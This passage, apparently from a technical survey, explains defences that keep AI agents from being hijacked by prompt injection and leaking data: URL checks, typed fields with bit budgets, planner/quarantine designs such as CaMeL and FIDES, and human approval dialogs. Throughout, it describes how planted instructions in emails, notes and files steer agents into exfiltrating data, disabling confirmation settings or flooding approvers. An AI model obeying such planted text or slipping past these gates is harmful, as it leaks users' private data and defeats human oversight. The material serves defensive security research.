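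Lists of trusted sites also go out of date. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes an attack that sent stolen data to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers who demonstrated the attack had bought it for about five dollars. The security controls detected nothing unusual because the traffic was going to a trusted domain.

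OpenAI's rule applies to the exact address instead of the site. An independent crawler records public web addresses, much as a search engine does, without access to users' conversations or accounts. When the agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the software checks whether the crawler has already recorded it. If so, the agent can load the page or image. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

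This rule protects confidentiality by limiting where an address can come from. If a hijacked agent builds a new address that contains an employee's name, the crawler is unlikely to have recorded it, so the agent cannot fetch it unnoticed. The crawler's independence matters because an index that learned addresses from conversations might treat a leaked one as public. OpenAI claims only that a public address is much less likely to contain the user's private data. The rule does not make a page's contents trustworthy, so a page that loads automatically may still contain an injection.

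OpenAI calls the broader check Safe Url. It aims to detect when information from the conversation would go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Small applications that the agent creates in ChatGPT run in a sandbox that similarly asks the user about unexpected communications.

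The problem these checks address is several years old. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a leak reported to OpenAI in early 2023 that needed no click from the user. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, and in May 2023 Microsoft responded by generally preventing the chat from loading images. That rule is simpler and stricter than OpenAI's, but it also blocks harmless images.

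### How much a narrow field can carry

Restricting data types can protect an agent from incoming text as well as limit what it sends. In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the model that reads untrusted text pass only four kinds of value to the model that chooses actions: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote. None of these can contain an instruction from a stranger.

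Narrow types protect less at an outlet than at an input, because even a number, which cannot give the agent orders, can contain a secret. The useful measure is how many bits of information a field can carry, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. A choice among N values carries at most log₂ N bits, so a field with 8 permitted values carries at most 3.

Suppose a hijacked agent has read a six-digit login code. There are a million possible codes, so the code contains log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits. Six choices among eight values have 8⁶ = 262,144 possible combinations, which is too few to distinguish every code. Seven have 8⁷ = 2,097,152, so seven calls to a tool with only eight permitted values can carry any code. The same calculation gives the capacity of other fields:

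| What the field accepts | Most it can carry per call | Calls enough for any six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 1 bit | 20 |
| one of 8 values | 3 bits | 7 |
| one hourly slot in a week of nine-hour days (63 slots) | about 6 bits | 4 |
| a date within one year | about 8.5 bits | 3 |
| a 32-bit whole number | 32 bits | 1 |

These are upper limits, which assume that the attacker controls every choice and can observe it. A developer should set a range for a number and not just declare it to be a number, because an unrestricted 32-bit field can hold the whole code, even though no attacker could use it to give the agent an instruction.

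Lists also need a length limit. Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent negotiates meetings by sending the other person a list of proposed times. A single time chosen from a week of 63 slots carries about 6 bits, but a list can include or omit each slot, so one message can carry up to 63 bits. Their design reduces the danger because the model with access to the calendar never reads the other person's emails.

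Narrow fields can also leave out information that the task needs. Jacob and colleagues found that their method stopped the attacks in all three applications they tested, but preserved the agent's usefulness only in shopping and scheduling. In the third, a bug-fixing agent, the model that writes the repair receives a file number and line numbers but not the user's description of the bug.

### Budgets for each sink

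Seven small choices can carry a login code, so a gate that judges each call separately will miss the total amount leaked. Metere gives each sink an allowance of bits that refills at a set rate. A scanner estimates how much hidden data each message could contain, and the monitor deducts that amount from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

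The aim is to slow leakage rather than eliminate it, because a hijacked agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Suppose a tool accepts one of eight values, and its allowance holds at most 6 bits and refills by 3 bits a day. If the monitor deducts 3 bits for every call, the agent can make two calls immediately and then one a day. The seven calls needed to leak a login code would take five days, by which time the code would probably have expired. A password might still be valid, so the right rate depends on how long the secrets stay useful.

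A typed field, such as a choice among eight values, makes this accounting more reliable because the maximum leak is known in advance. With free text, the monitor depends on the scanner's estimate, and if that is too low, the agent can leak more than the budget allows.

Budgets work best for outlets that an agent seldom uses. An agent that assigns one of eight priorities to 200 support requests a day needs an allowance of 600 bits a day, which is enough to leak 28 login codes. An attacker who can observe several sinks can also combine what leaks through each, so the developer may need a common limit for them. *Agent libOS* has a similar safeguard for ordinary resources such as tool calls and bytes. It counts a sub-agent's use against its own allowance and that of every agent above it, so an agent cannot get a new allowance by starting a sub-agent.

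### Why a shell is hard to type

A single shell command can change files, contact servers and start other programs, so one call may use many different sinks. Its effect also depends on things outside its text, such as the contents of a script or the settings of the program it runs.

Rules that match the text of a command are therefore easy to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in Claude Code, in which the permission system checked only the first part of a chained command against the list of forbidden commands. Even a matcher without such faults could miss a forbidden action inside a Python program that the command starts.

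*Tether* (2026) proposes observing what a command does instead of guessing from its text. Running the command directly could damage files or leak data before the monitor could stop it, so *Tether* runs it in a temporary layer over the file system, where changes do not affect the real files, and records its requests to the operating system. A local proxy intercepts any network requests. The monitor then applies its policy to the observed actions, such as writing a file or contacting a server.

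Developers can instead replace the shell with narrower tools, which may have to leave out many of a program's features. The version-control program Git, for example, has options and settings that can start other programs or change where data goes, so blocking a few dangerous ones is not enough. *Agent libOS* offers typed Git operations for tasks such as inspecting changes, managing branches and pushing to remote servers that the repository already lists. Its tools do not let the agent clone a repository, add a remote server, change Git's configuration or supply arbitrary options.

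Each omission makes the gate easier to analyse but leaves the missing work to someone else. For instance, an agent that needs a copy of another project must ask the user to fetch it. Zhou and colleagues make a similar complaint about the one-step bibliography tool, which they call "safe, but inflexible".

*Agent libOS* also warns that an agent with separate permission to run an interpreter can use it to start Git with the user's full authority. A developer who adds typed tools therefore has to remove the shell and any interpreter, or confine them with an operating-system sandbox.

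## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the three latest emails and send them to a colleague on Slack, and none of the emails contains an attack. As Costa and colleagues point out, an ordinary agent still has the emails in its prompt when it calls the messaging tool, so the call counts as untrusted and a strict monitor has to refuse it or ask the user.

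But the agent didn't need to read the emails to send them. Suppose the harness keeps the emails in a variable and gives the planner model, which chooses the tool calls, only the variable's name. Then the choice of call depends only on the user's words, and the monitor can allow it.

### Two models and a controller

The idea goes back to Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The planner model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs both models, carries out the tool calls and stores the results in variables.

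To summarise an email, the planner first requests the latest message. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the planner only that name. When the planner requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2. The planner then writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the reply.

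If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything. The summary also has to stay out of the planner's prompt, because it might repeat the instruction. Willison makes an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can verify that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner.

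Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. The user also still reads text that an attacker may have influenced. A summary could tell the user to paste an encoded copy of their private data into a website to see a funny picture.

Willison learned of another weakness in the pattern two years later. An attacker who cannot choose which tool the agent calls may still be able to choose the call's arguments.

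### Turning the request into a program

Researchers at Google DeepMind described this weakness in 2025 and proposed CaMeL to deal with it. One of their examples, which Willison reproduces in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), is a request to send Bob a document he asked for at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are both in the meeting notes. From the request and the descriptions of the tools, the planner writes a program along these lines:

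```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, Text)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to = address, attachment = document)
```

The rest of the process, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues summarise in *CaMeLoT* (2026), works as follows:

1. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The program is in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already write well.
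2. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns a value in the requested format.
3. The interpreter attaches two records to every value: its sources and the people who may read it. The records for `address`, for instance, show that it came from the notes by way of the quarantined model.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their records. The policy is a short Python function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

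Now suppose someone who can edit the notes has added instructions to give a different address for Bob and forward all the user's files.

| | Honest notes | Notes with planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | find, extract, fetch, send | the same |
| `title` | the document Bob wanted | possibly another document |
| `address` | Bob's | possibly the attacker's |
| Forwarding all files | not in the program | still not in the program |

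The planner finished the program before anyone opened the notes, so nothing in them can add a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls can only follow paths that trusted information has set in advance. But the notes can still change the address, and without a policy the program would send the document to the attacker.

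In a similar example, Willison's policy sends the email if the user already trusts the recipient's address, and otherwise asks the user. A policy can also check the recipient against the record of who may read the document. If only the user and Bob may read it, the policy blocks an email to the attacker's address. If the attacker instead changes the title so that a different document goes to Bob, the same check blocks the email, provided Bob may not read that document.

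The policy needs something to compare the address with, such as a contact list or the document's readers. Checking only where the address came from would not work as well. Bob's real address and the attacker's both come from the notes, so a rule that the recipient must come from the user's own request would block both.

Some tampering gets past these policies. If the planted text makes the agent choose a different document that Bob is allowed to read, he receives the wrong file. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which the agent then sends. A policy could require the contents to be trusted as well, but then the agent could not send a summary of a stranger's email.

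An attacker can also influence any choice the program makes based on untrusted text. If the program sends the document immediately when the notes call it urgent and otherwise saves a draft, anyone who can edit the notes can decide which happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, because both branches were already in the program. The protection is therefore weaker for a program with many consequential branches.

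Separating the models can also improve privacy. The company that runs the planner receives the user's request but not the notes, and a smaller quarantined model might run on the user's own machine.

### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL applies the policy for `send_email` only when the program reaches that line. By then the program has run two queries and fetched a document. In a longer task, a late refusal wastes more work and may leave changes that someone has to undo. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts and must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only after the agent has analysed the alert.

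CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the program before any tool runs. It first converts the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the points the program can reach and the moves between them. A condition creates two routes, and a loop may repeat or end after each pass. CaMeLoT then marks which tool the program calls at each point and whether the arguments could come from an untrusted source.

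A model checker, a program that examines every route through such a map, tests the result against rules in temporal logic. This is a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. One rule is

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

where AG means "at every point on every route". In Nikolaou and colleagues' example, a three-line program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in them and sends a message there. The program breaks the rule, and the model checker returns the route that leads to the violation. CaMeLoT describes this route in words and asks the planner to repair the program.

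The repair request contains no untrusted text, because no tool has run yet. Retrying after a failed run is less safe. *The LLMbda Calculus* criticises CaMeL because an outside observer could learn something about the data from repeated refusals and retries.

Temporal rules can also require that something happen. For example, a rule might say that the agent must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. A policy that checks one call at a time cannot enforce this rule, because no single call breaks it. Failing to act can help an attacker, as when the agent never disconnects a compromised computer. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security team, chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can express, and an unsafe program to break each one. CaMeLoT rejected all seven programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. Because of how the rules were chosen, the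 result shows a difference in which rules the systems can enforce, but it is weak evidence of how often either would stop a real attack.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request to reject programs that are safe but don't complete the task. A model fills in templates such as "this tool only after that one", and ordinary code discards any rules that name unknown tools and translates the rest into logic. On 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the model identified exactly the required actions. On the others, a mistake could block a good program or let an incomplete one through, but the fixed security rules would still apply.

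Some facts are not available before the program runs, such as who may read a file or who wrote a calendar entry. CaMeLoT treats values of uncertain origin as untrusted and leaves CaMeL to check who may read the data. It could reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies for AgentDojo's tools. Excluding 22 tasks that failed under both systems, the two agreed on 59 of the remaining 75. Nine programs passed only CaMeLoT, and seven passed only CaMeL. CaMeLoT's advance check therefore saves work but cannot replace CaMeL's check at each call.

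The programming language also limits what an advance check can establish. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexible types, error handling and support for programs that inspect themselves make such analysis difficult, and proposes a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions. CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL's restricted Python, which already excludes open-ended loops, and has the planner rewrite operations the check cannot analyse, such as changing a list in place.

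### When one agent instructs another

In his 2023 proposal, Willison warned against feeding one model's output into another, because that output can carry an injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this problem in a team of agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent had two sub-agents, one that searched a database and one that sent emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

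The planted text did not change the programs of the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it to Julie. The messaging agent treated this sentence as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction in the summary. The planner then wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the attacker.

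Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They had set no security policies, and a rule about email recipients might have stopped this message. But that rule could not have relied on the data's history, because the messaging agent received the summary as trusted input. They also prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, there is some request for which that data can change an agent's program. The proof assumes that users can ask the agents to combine their tools freely.

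Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request to a sub-agent into a message for the sub-agent's planner and a set of variables that the planner can't read. In the applicants example, the message would be an instruction to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, and the summary would be passed as a variable. The interpreter refuses any request whose message depends on a tool's output. Each variable keeps a record of its sources and permitted readers, so a policy can still use that information in the sub-agent. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in the researchers' tests.

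The design covers teams in which each sub-agent takes requests from a single parent. Agents that share a memory, talk to one another as equals or exchange messages in a circle lack this clear boundary, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave them to future work. Even in the teams the design covers, the guarantee depends on the interpreter recording every dependency, which CaMeL's current interpreter does not always do.

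### Tasks that do not fit a fixed program

CaMeL's planner has to write code that uses a tool's result before the result exists, so it needs to know the format in advance. An ordinary agent can call the tool and work out the format from the result. The tool descriptions in AgentDojo, and in a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks called AssetOpsBench, do not specify the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every tool before CaMeL performed reasonably. They consider this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools. It would be more work for a user who regularly connects new servers.

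Tasks whose next step depends on what a text says are harder to accommodate. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by this criterion, and their percentages correspond to the following numbers:

| What the task needs | Tasks out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Moving data between tools without reading it | 26 |
| Having a quarantined model read something, with the same steps whatever it says | 51 |
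| Steps that depend on what the data says | 20 |

The last group includes only 2 of the 40 tasks in the suite for email, calendar and files, but 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks. A fixed program can handle some of them with a condition, such as creating a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request. A condition is not enough when the user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, as many of the banking tasks require. If an attacker can edit that file, no rule about who chose the steps can distinguish the genuine instructions from the planted ones, because they all come from a file the user told the agent to follow.

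Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failures on legitimate tasks to programs written before the data was available. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, but the program didn't include one. In other cases, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. An ordinary agent might notice the substitution when it reads the answer, but a fixed program may continue with the wrong data. In their tests, the stronger models failed fewer tasks because of these restrictions.

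### Hiding only what would change the label

Microsoft's FIDES gives the agent more freedom than CaMeL does. The planner still chooses one call at a time, and FIDES hides only the parts of a result that would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, if the agent fetches an email in a trusted context, the planner might see when it arrived but only variable names in place of the subject and text. If the context is already untrusted, FIDES shows further untrusted text in full, since hiding it would no longer protect the label.

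The planner can use a hidden value in three ways:

- It can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the contents.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. The answer goes into another variable. If the planner has restricted it to yes or no, or to a list of options, it can look at the answer without exposing itself to a stranger's sentences.
- It can reveal the contents in full. The context then takes on their label, and the monitor may refuse later calls.

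Costa and colleagues show how restricted answers help when an agent is told to create a calendar entry if one of the latest emails contains a meeting request. The planner has the quarantined model check for one and reads its yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. An attacker can get a bogus meeting added to the calendar but cannot make the agent forward the mailbox.

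Even a yes is untrusted if it comes from untrusted text, so the strict rule would still treat the calendar call as untrusted. Costa and colleagues therefore add the answer's type to its label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no for a consequential call while rejecting untrusted free text. But the labels do not count answers, so an attacker who controls several can choose among more outcomes than the type of a single answer allows. Costa and colleagues also left restricted answers out of the planner they tested, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them. Their results therefore do not show how well this method works.

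In FIDES, the planner model decides when to reveal a hidden value, which brings it into the planner's context. The planner's instructions, reprinted in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tell it to rely on the quarantined model's answers and to reveal the value only if those answers are not enough. The planner may still reveal a value unnecessarily, so the security guarantee comes from the policy check that follows. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policies, some attacks succeeded.

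A model that never reads untrusted text can also make a poor decision. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the trusted amounts and dates, but the description of a transaction, which an attacker could have written, stayed in a variable. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The change broke no policy, because untrusted text had not influenced the decision, but the description might have explained the payment.

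### Which products keep the planner apart

An SC Media article from the security company Sophos claims that no mainstream agent harness has adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. It also claims that no version of CaMeL is ready for production. It recommends that firms take other measures for now, such as sandboxing agents and keeping passwords away from them. The article is undated, but it appeared in 2026, no earlier than April, because it cites a study from that month.

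Microsoft has made the Dual LLM pattern available to developers. It announced the release of FIDES within the Agent Framework in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026). According to Microsoft's documentation, a developer turns on FIDES by attaching a single component, which adds the checks, the tools for hidden values and the planner's instructions.

The company's June article gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub and can read reports, post comments, and read and write files. After each tool call, the software moves untrusted content into variables. The developer has marked only the tool that reads reports as safe in an untrusted context. If the planner reveals a report and then tries to write a file, the software asks a person to review the call, or blocks it if the developer has chosen that setting.

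This working implementation separates the planner from the reader, but it protects only agents whose developers turn it on, and Microsoft still described it as a prototype in June. The experimental feature in Copilot's command-line version does less because, by Microsoft's description, untrusted text still reaches the model.

*Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (Gülen, 2025) describes a related check in Chrome. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each action the browser agent proposes with the user's goal. Google says the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design, but Chrome's planner does read web pages, and Google acknowledges that this leaves it vulnerable to prompt injection. Chrome isolates the critic instead. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and can veto it. Claude Code's classifier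 similarly evaluates actions without reading tool results. An injection can still change the agent's plan, and the user then depends on another model to block the resulting actions.

Judging by what the makers have published, SC Media's claim therefore still appears correct for the finished products it names. Developers who build their own agents, however, now have a version they can use. Four of the five products are mainly coding tools, which may partly explain the slow adoption. A coding agent can seldom write its whole program in advance because it reads a file, runs a test and chooses its next edit based on the error message.

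## Deciding which actions still need a person

A monitor can determine that a message would reach someone its label does not cover, but not whether the user wants that person to have it. Alex may have decided this morning to let Marco see the sales figures early, but that would not change the label on Priya's email. Similarly, if a bug report proposes deleting a folder, the monitor can trace the proposal to an outsider, but the folder may be obsolete. In both cases the policy forbids something that may be legitimate, so someone who knows what the user wants has to decide.

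### Declassification and endorsement

If Alex lets Marco have the figures, that is declassification. Its counterpart for integrity is endorsement, in which a person vouches for untrusted data so that it may influence actions that normally require trusted data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes both as ways to relax a policy's restrictions. The two are independent, so endorsing the bug report would let it guide the agent's actions without changing who may read it.

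In a conventional program, the programmer can write such exceptions, or endorsements, into the code. An agent's model chooses new steps for each task, so someone would also have to write new endorsements for each task, as Dongol (2026) points out in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*. In practice, the user has to supply them while the agent is working.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* compares endorsing data with approving calls one at a time. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each needing a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can make all ten without asking again. Prudentia, the paper's FIDES-based agent, can choose between the two, because an endorsement wastes the user's time if no consequential call follows.

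With endorsement, the user answers fewer questions, but more depends on one answer. If the email also contains an instruction in white text on a white background, as in the ShadowLeak attack, and the user endorses the email without noticing it, the instruction becomes as trusted as the list. A safe endorsement dialog would therefore have to show all the text the agent will read, not the email as a mail program displays it.

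Prudentia has no equivalent option for declassification. Whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user approves individual calls instead. For example, Alex may want Marco to have the sales total but not Priya's comments on it, and declassifying all of Priya's email would release both.

### When to ask and when to block

A reasonable rule is to ask the user when an action fails the policy, is hard to undo, and is something the user can judge. Asking about an action that complies with the policy adds little protection against prompt injection. If an action is easy to undo, such as an edit to a file under version control, the user can review it later. Releasing data is almost always hard to undo, because the recipient may already have read it. Alex can judge whether Marco should see the figures, but probably not whether an unfamiliar server is safe or what a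 300-line script will do.

Published rule sets use similar criteria. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) first applies rules that forbid dangerous actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows with coding agents, lets agents read freely and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders. Writing anywhere else in the home folder always requires approval, because a change to the agent's own configuration could alter its permissions. Submitting a workflow also requires approval, even if the user has turned off approval prompts for routine commands.

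If the user can't judge an action, the gate should normally block it, since asking would only shift the blame to the user. Blocking also makes sense when the agent has a safer way to do the task, and OpenAI's Safe Url sometimes does this. Missing information is another reason to block. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that returns "unknown" if its record of where a file came from is incomplete. In the configuration they tested, the gate blocks these actions along with known violations, and a person asked to decide would have had the same incomplete record.

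The agent should also have no way to change the gate's settings. Dongol analyses a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, whose agent mode asked the user to confirm terminal commands but not changes to project files. One of those files contained a setting that turned off every confirmation. Text planted in a source file could make the agent change that setting and then run a command without confirmation. The editor now asks before the agent edits these settings.

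### What an approval must cover

Suppose Alex's agent asks to email a report to Priya, and Alex approves whichever email the agent sends next. Before sending the report, the agent follows a planted instruction and emails an attacker. That email uses up Alex's approval. If Alex had approved only the exact email to Priya, the monitor would have refused the one to the attacker.

Dongol proved this difference in small formal models. The proof compares an agent under attack with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The defence holds if an attacker can obtain only leaks and actions that the reference agent would also allow. Approving the next call to a tool fails this test for both leaks and actions, while approving one exact call passes for both, provided that the model does not obey planted instructions forever. However, in Dongol's example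 the exact rule also blocks the agent's honest reply.

An exact approval has to fix more than the name of the tool:

- The arguments and the tool's version both matter. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* describes a call to GitHub's tool server that left out a setting named "private". The version in use at the time of approval treated the omission as private, but an older version treated it as public.
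- The approval must cover every recipient, including people who receive a copy.
- It must also cover the data itself. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) extends this to the files that an approved file refers to, because an attacker can change those and leave the approved one alone.
- It should expire and work only once. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also ties the user's confirmation to the current state of the relevant records, so a refund approved before an order changed would need a new confirmation.

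Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built a gateway that enforces most of this (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026). When a call needs approval, the gateway stores it and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes. The user's phone signs the digest. The gateway then runs its stored copy once, or refuses if the agent has submitted different arguments in the meantime. European payment rules similarly tie a payment code to the amount and payee the customer sees.

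Many frameworks for building agents allow a call to change between approval and execution. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks and could test for this in eight approval mechanisms. Three tied the approval to the call, one did so partially, and four let another party change the call after the user had approved it. Two of those four, LangGraph and Agno, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes. Exploiting this requires access to that state or to the function that resumes the run, so planted text alone may not be enough. In five of the mechanisms, one approval could also authorise the same call twice if someone restored an earlier saved state.

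### What the dialog should show

Approving the exact call protects the user only if the dialog describes that call correctly. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of an agent that should email a report to the user's boss but adds a blind copy to an attacker. If the agent writes the dialog, it can leave out the attacker. The gateway instead builds the dialog from the stored call, lists both recipients and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted.

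They tested this with 15 language models as approvers. The models refused an average of 30% of attacks when shown the agent's descriptions and 98% when shown the gateway's dialogs. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown in the gateway's dialogs, mostly because the test messages contained obvious placeholder text. The study did not test people, so the result applies only to products in which a model approves actions.

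When an action would release data, the dialog could name the new readers, as Microsoft suggests, and show the outgoing information, as OpenAI's Safe Url does. For example, Alex might see "This reply to Marco includes figures from Priya's email, which Marco cannot read", followed by the reply itself. Microsoft's sample rule for Teams gives only user IDs, so a finished dialog would need to replace them with names.

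Hossain and colleagues tested how much such details help people. In one of their scenarios, the user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a dialog that shows only the final step looks harmless. The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the dialog, with 20 people and 120 unsafe requests for each:

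| What the dialog showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version quotes the restriction, shows the exact call, and states in one sentence that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It does not call this a violation, and the user can open the records behind the statement. Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is unclear whether organising that information helped further, because the last two versions differed by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Half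 of all requests were unsafe, far more than a real user would see, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary work. Even with the best dialog, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description.

### Counting the prompts

The choice of rule affects how many questions a person must answer. Suppose an agent makes 120 calls in a session: 80 reads, 30 edits or commands inside a sandbox, 8 that send data to recipients cleared to receive it, and 2 that send data to recipients who are not cleared.

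| When the gate asks | Prompts |
|---|---|
| before every call except a read | 30 + 8 + 2 = 40 |
| before every call that leaves the sandbox | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| only if a sending call is untrusted or a recipient is not cleared | 2 |

The sandbox accounts for 30 of the 38 prompts saved, and the labels for the other 8. But the total of 2 prompts assumes that the sending calls stay trusted. With one label for the whole context, reading a stranger's web page at the start would cause label creep, and the same policy would require approval for all 10 sending calls. If the policy also requires trusted calls for edits and commands, the total returns to the original 40.

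Endorsing the web page would reduce the total to 3 prompts, one about the page and two about the uncleared recipients. The page could then influence the other 38 calls without anyone reviewing them. If the task allows it, keeping the page in a variable the planner does not read would avoid both the endorsement and the extra prompts.

Sandboxing and labels have both reduced the number of approvals agents need, though the measurements come from different settings. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* counted the approvals that agents would need across AgentDojo's tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 on average over five repetitions. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and hiding untrusted text from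 the planner, as FIDES does, reduced it to 18.8, with similar completion rates.

Telling the planner about the labels and policies can further reduce the number of approvals needed. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always asked.

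No person answered these prompts. The researchers counted each call that failed the policy as one approval and assumed the user would grant it. They included only tasks that the agent completed. In most failed tasks, the agent repeatedly attempted calls that the policy did not allow, so a real user would probably see more prompts than the researchers counted.

### Reviewing every high-impact action

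Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from security experts Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They want a policy engine to evaluate every tool call, but they would send high-impact actions to a person even when the policy allows them, however confident the automated system is.

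There is a good argument for keeping human approval alongside information-flow control, because an agent that misunderstands its task could send the wrong contract to the right client without breaking any rule about labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* accepts that information-flow control can replace human approval only for security, not for catching a model's mistakes or for reviews that regulations require.

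The usual reply is that too many reviews make each one worse. Microsoft argues that human approval "scales poorly" and "erodes vigilance", and the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers is consistent with this. Careful review also takes time. People needed 33 seconds per prompt with Hossain and colleagues' best dialog. At that rate, the 40 prompts in the invented session would take about 22 minutes, while two prompts would take about one minute.

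An attacker can also deliberately increase the number of approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven mechanisms for this, and none limited how many requests a hijacked agent could raise in a single run. Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. In simulations, flooding the approver with requests always succeeded without such limits and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. These rates depend on assumptions about how often a person overlooks a problem.

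Agents could ask for approval less often, and still keep a person involved, by having that person review more work at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan and later the finished code change. This suits code better than emails, because the user can inspect code before merging it, while emails take effect one at a time.

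The disagreement matters less if "high-impact" means a short list of actions, such as signing contracts or submitting a workflow in *PegasusAI Studio*. If two of the eight messages to cleared recipients in the invented session contained contracts, reviewing those as well would raise the number of prompts from 2 to 4. If a company classed every outgoing message as high-impact, the number would return to 10.

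## What the trusted component must be trusted to get right

In the invented session of 120 calls, a gate with labels refers two calls to a person and decides the other 118 on its own. Its decisions depend on things it can't verify, such as the rules someone wrote and the labels a server supplied. Security engineers call the full set of trusted components the trusted computing base.

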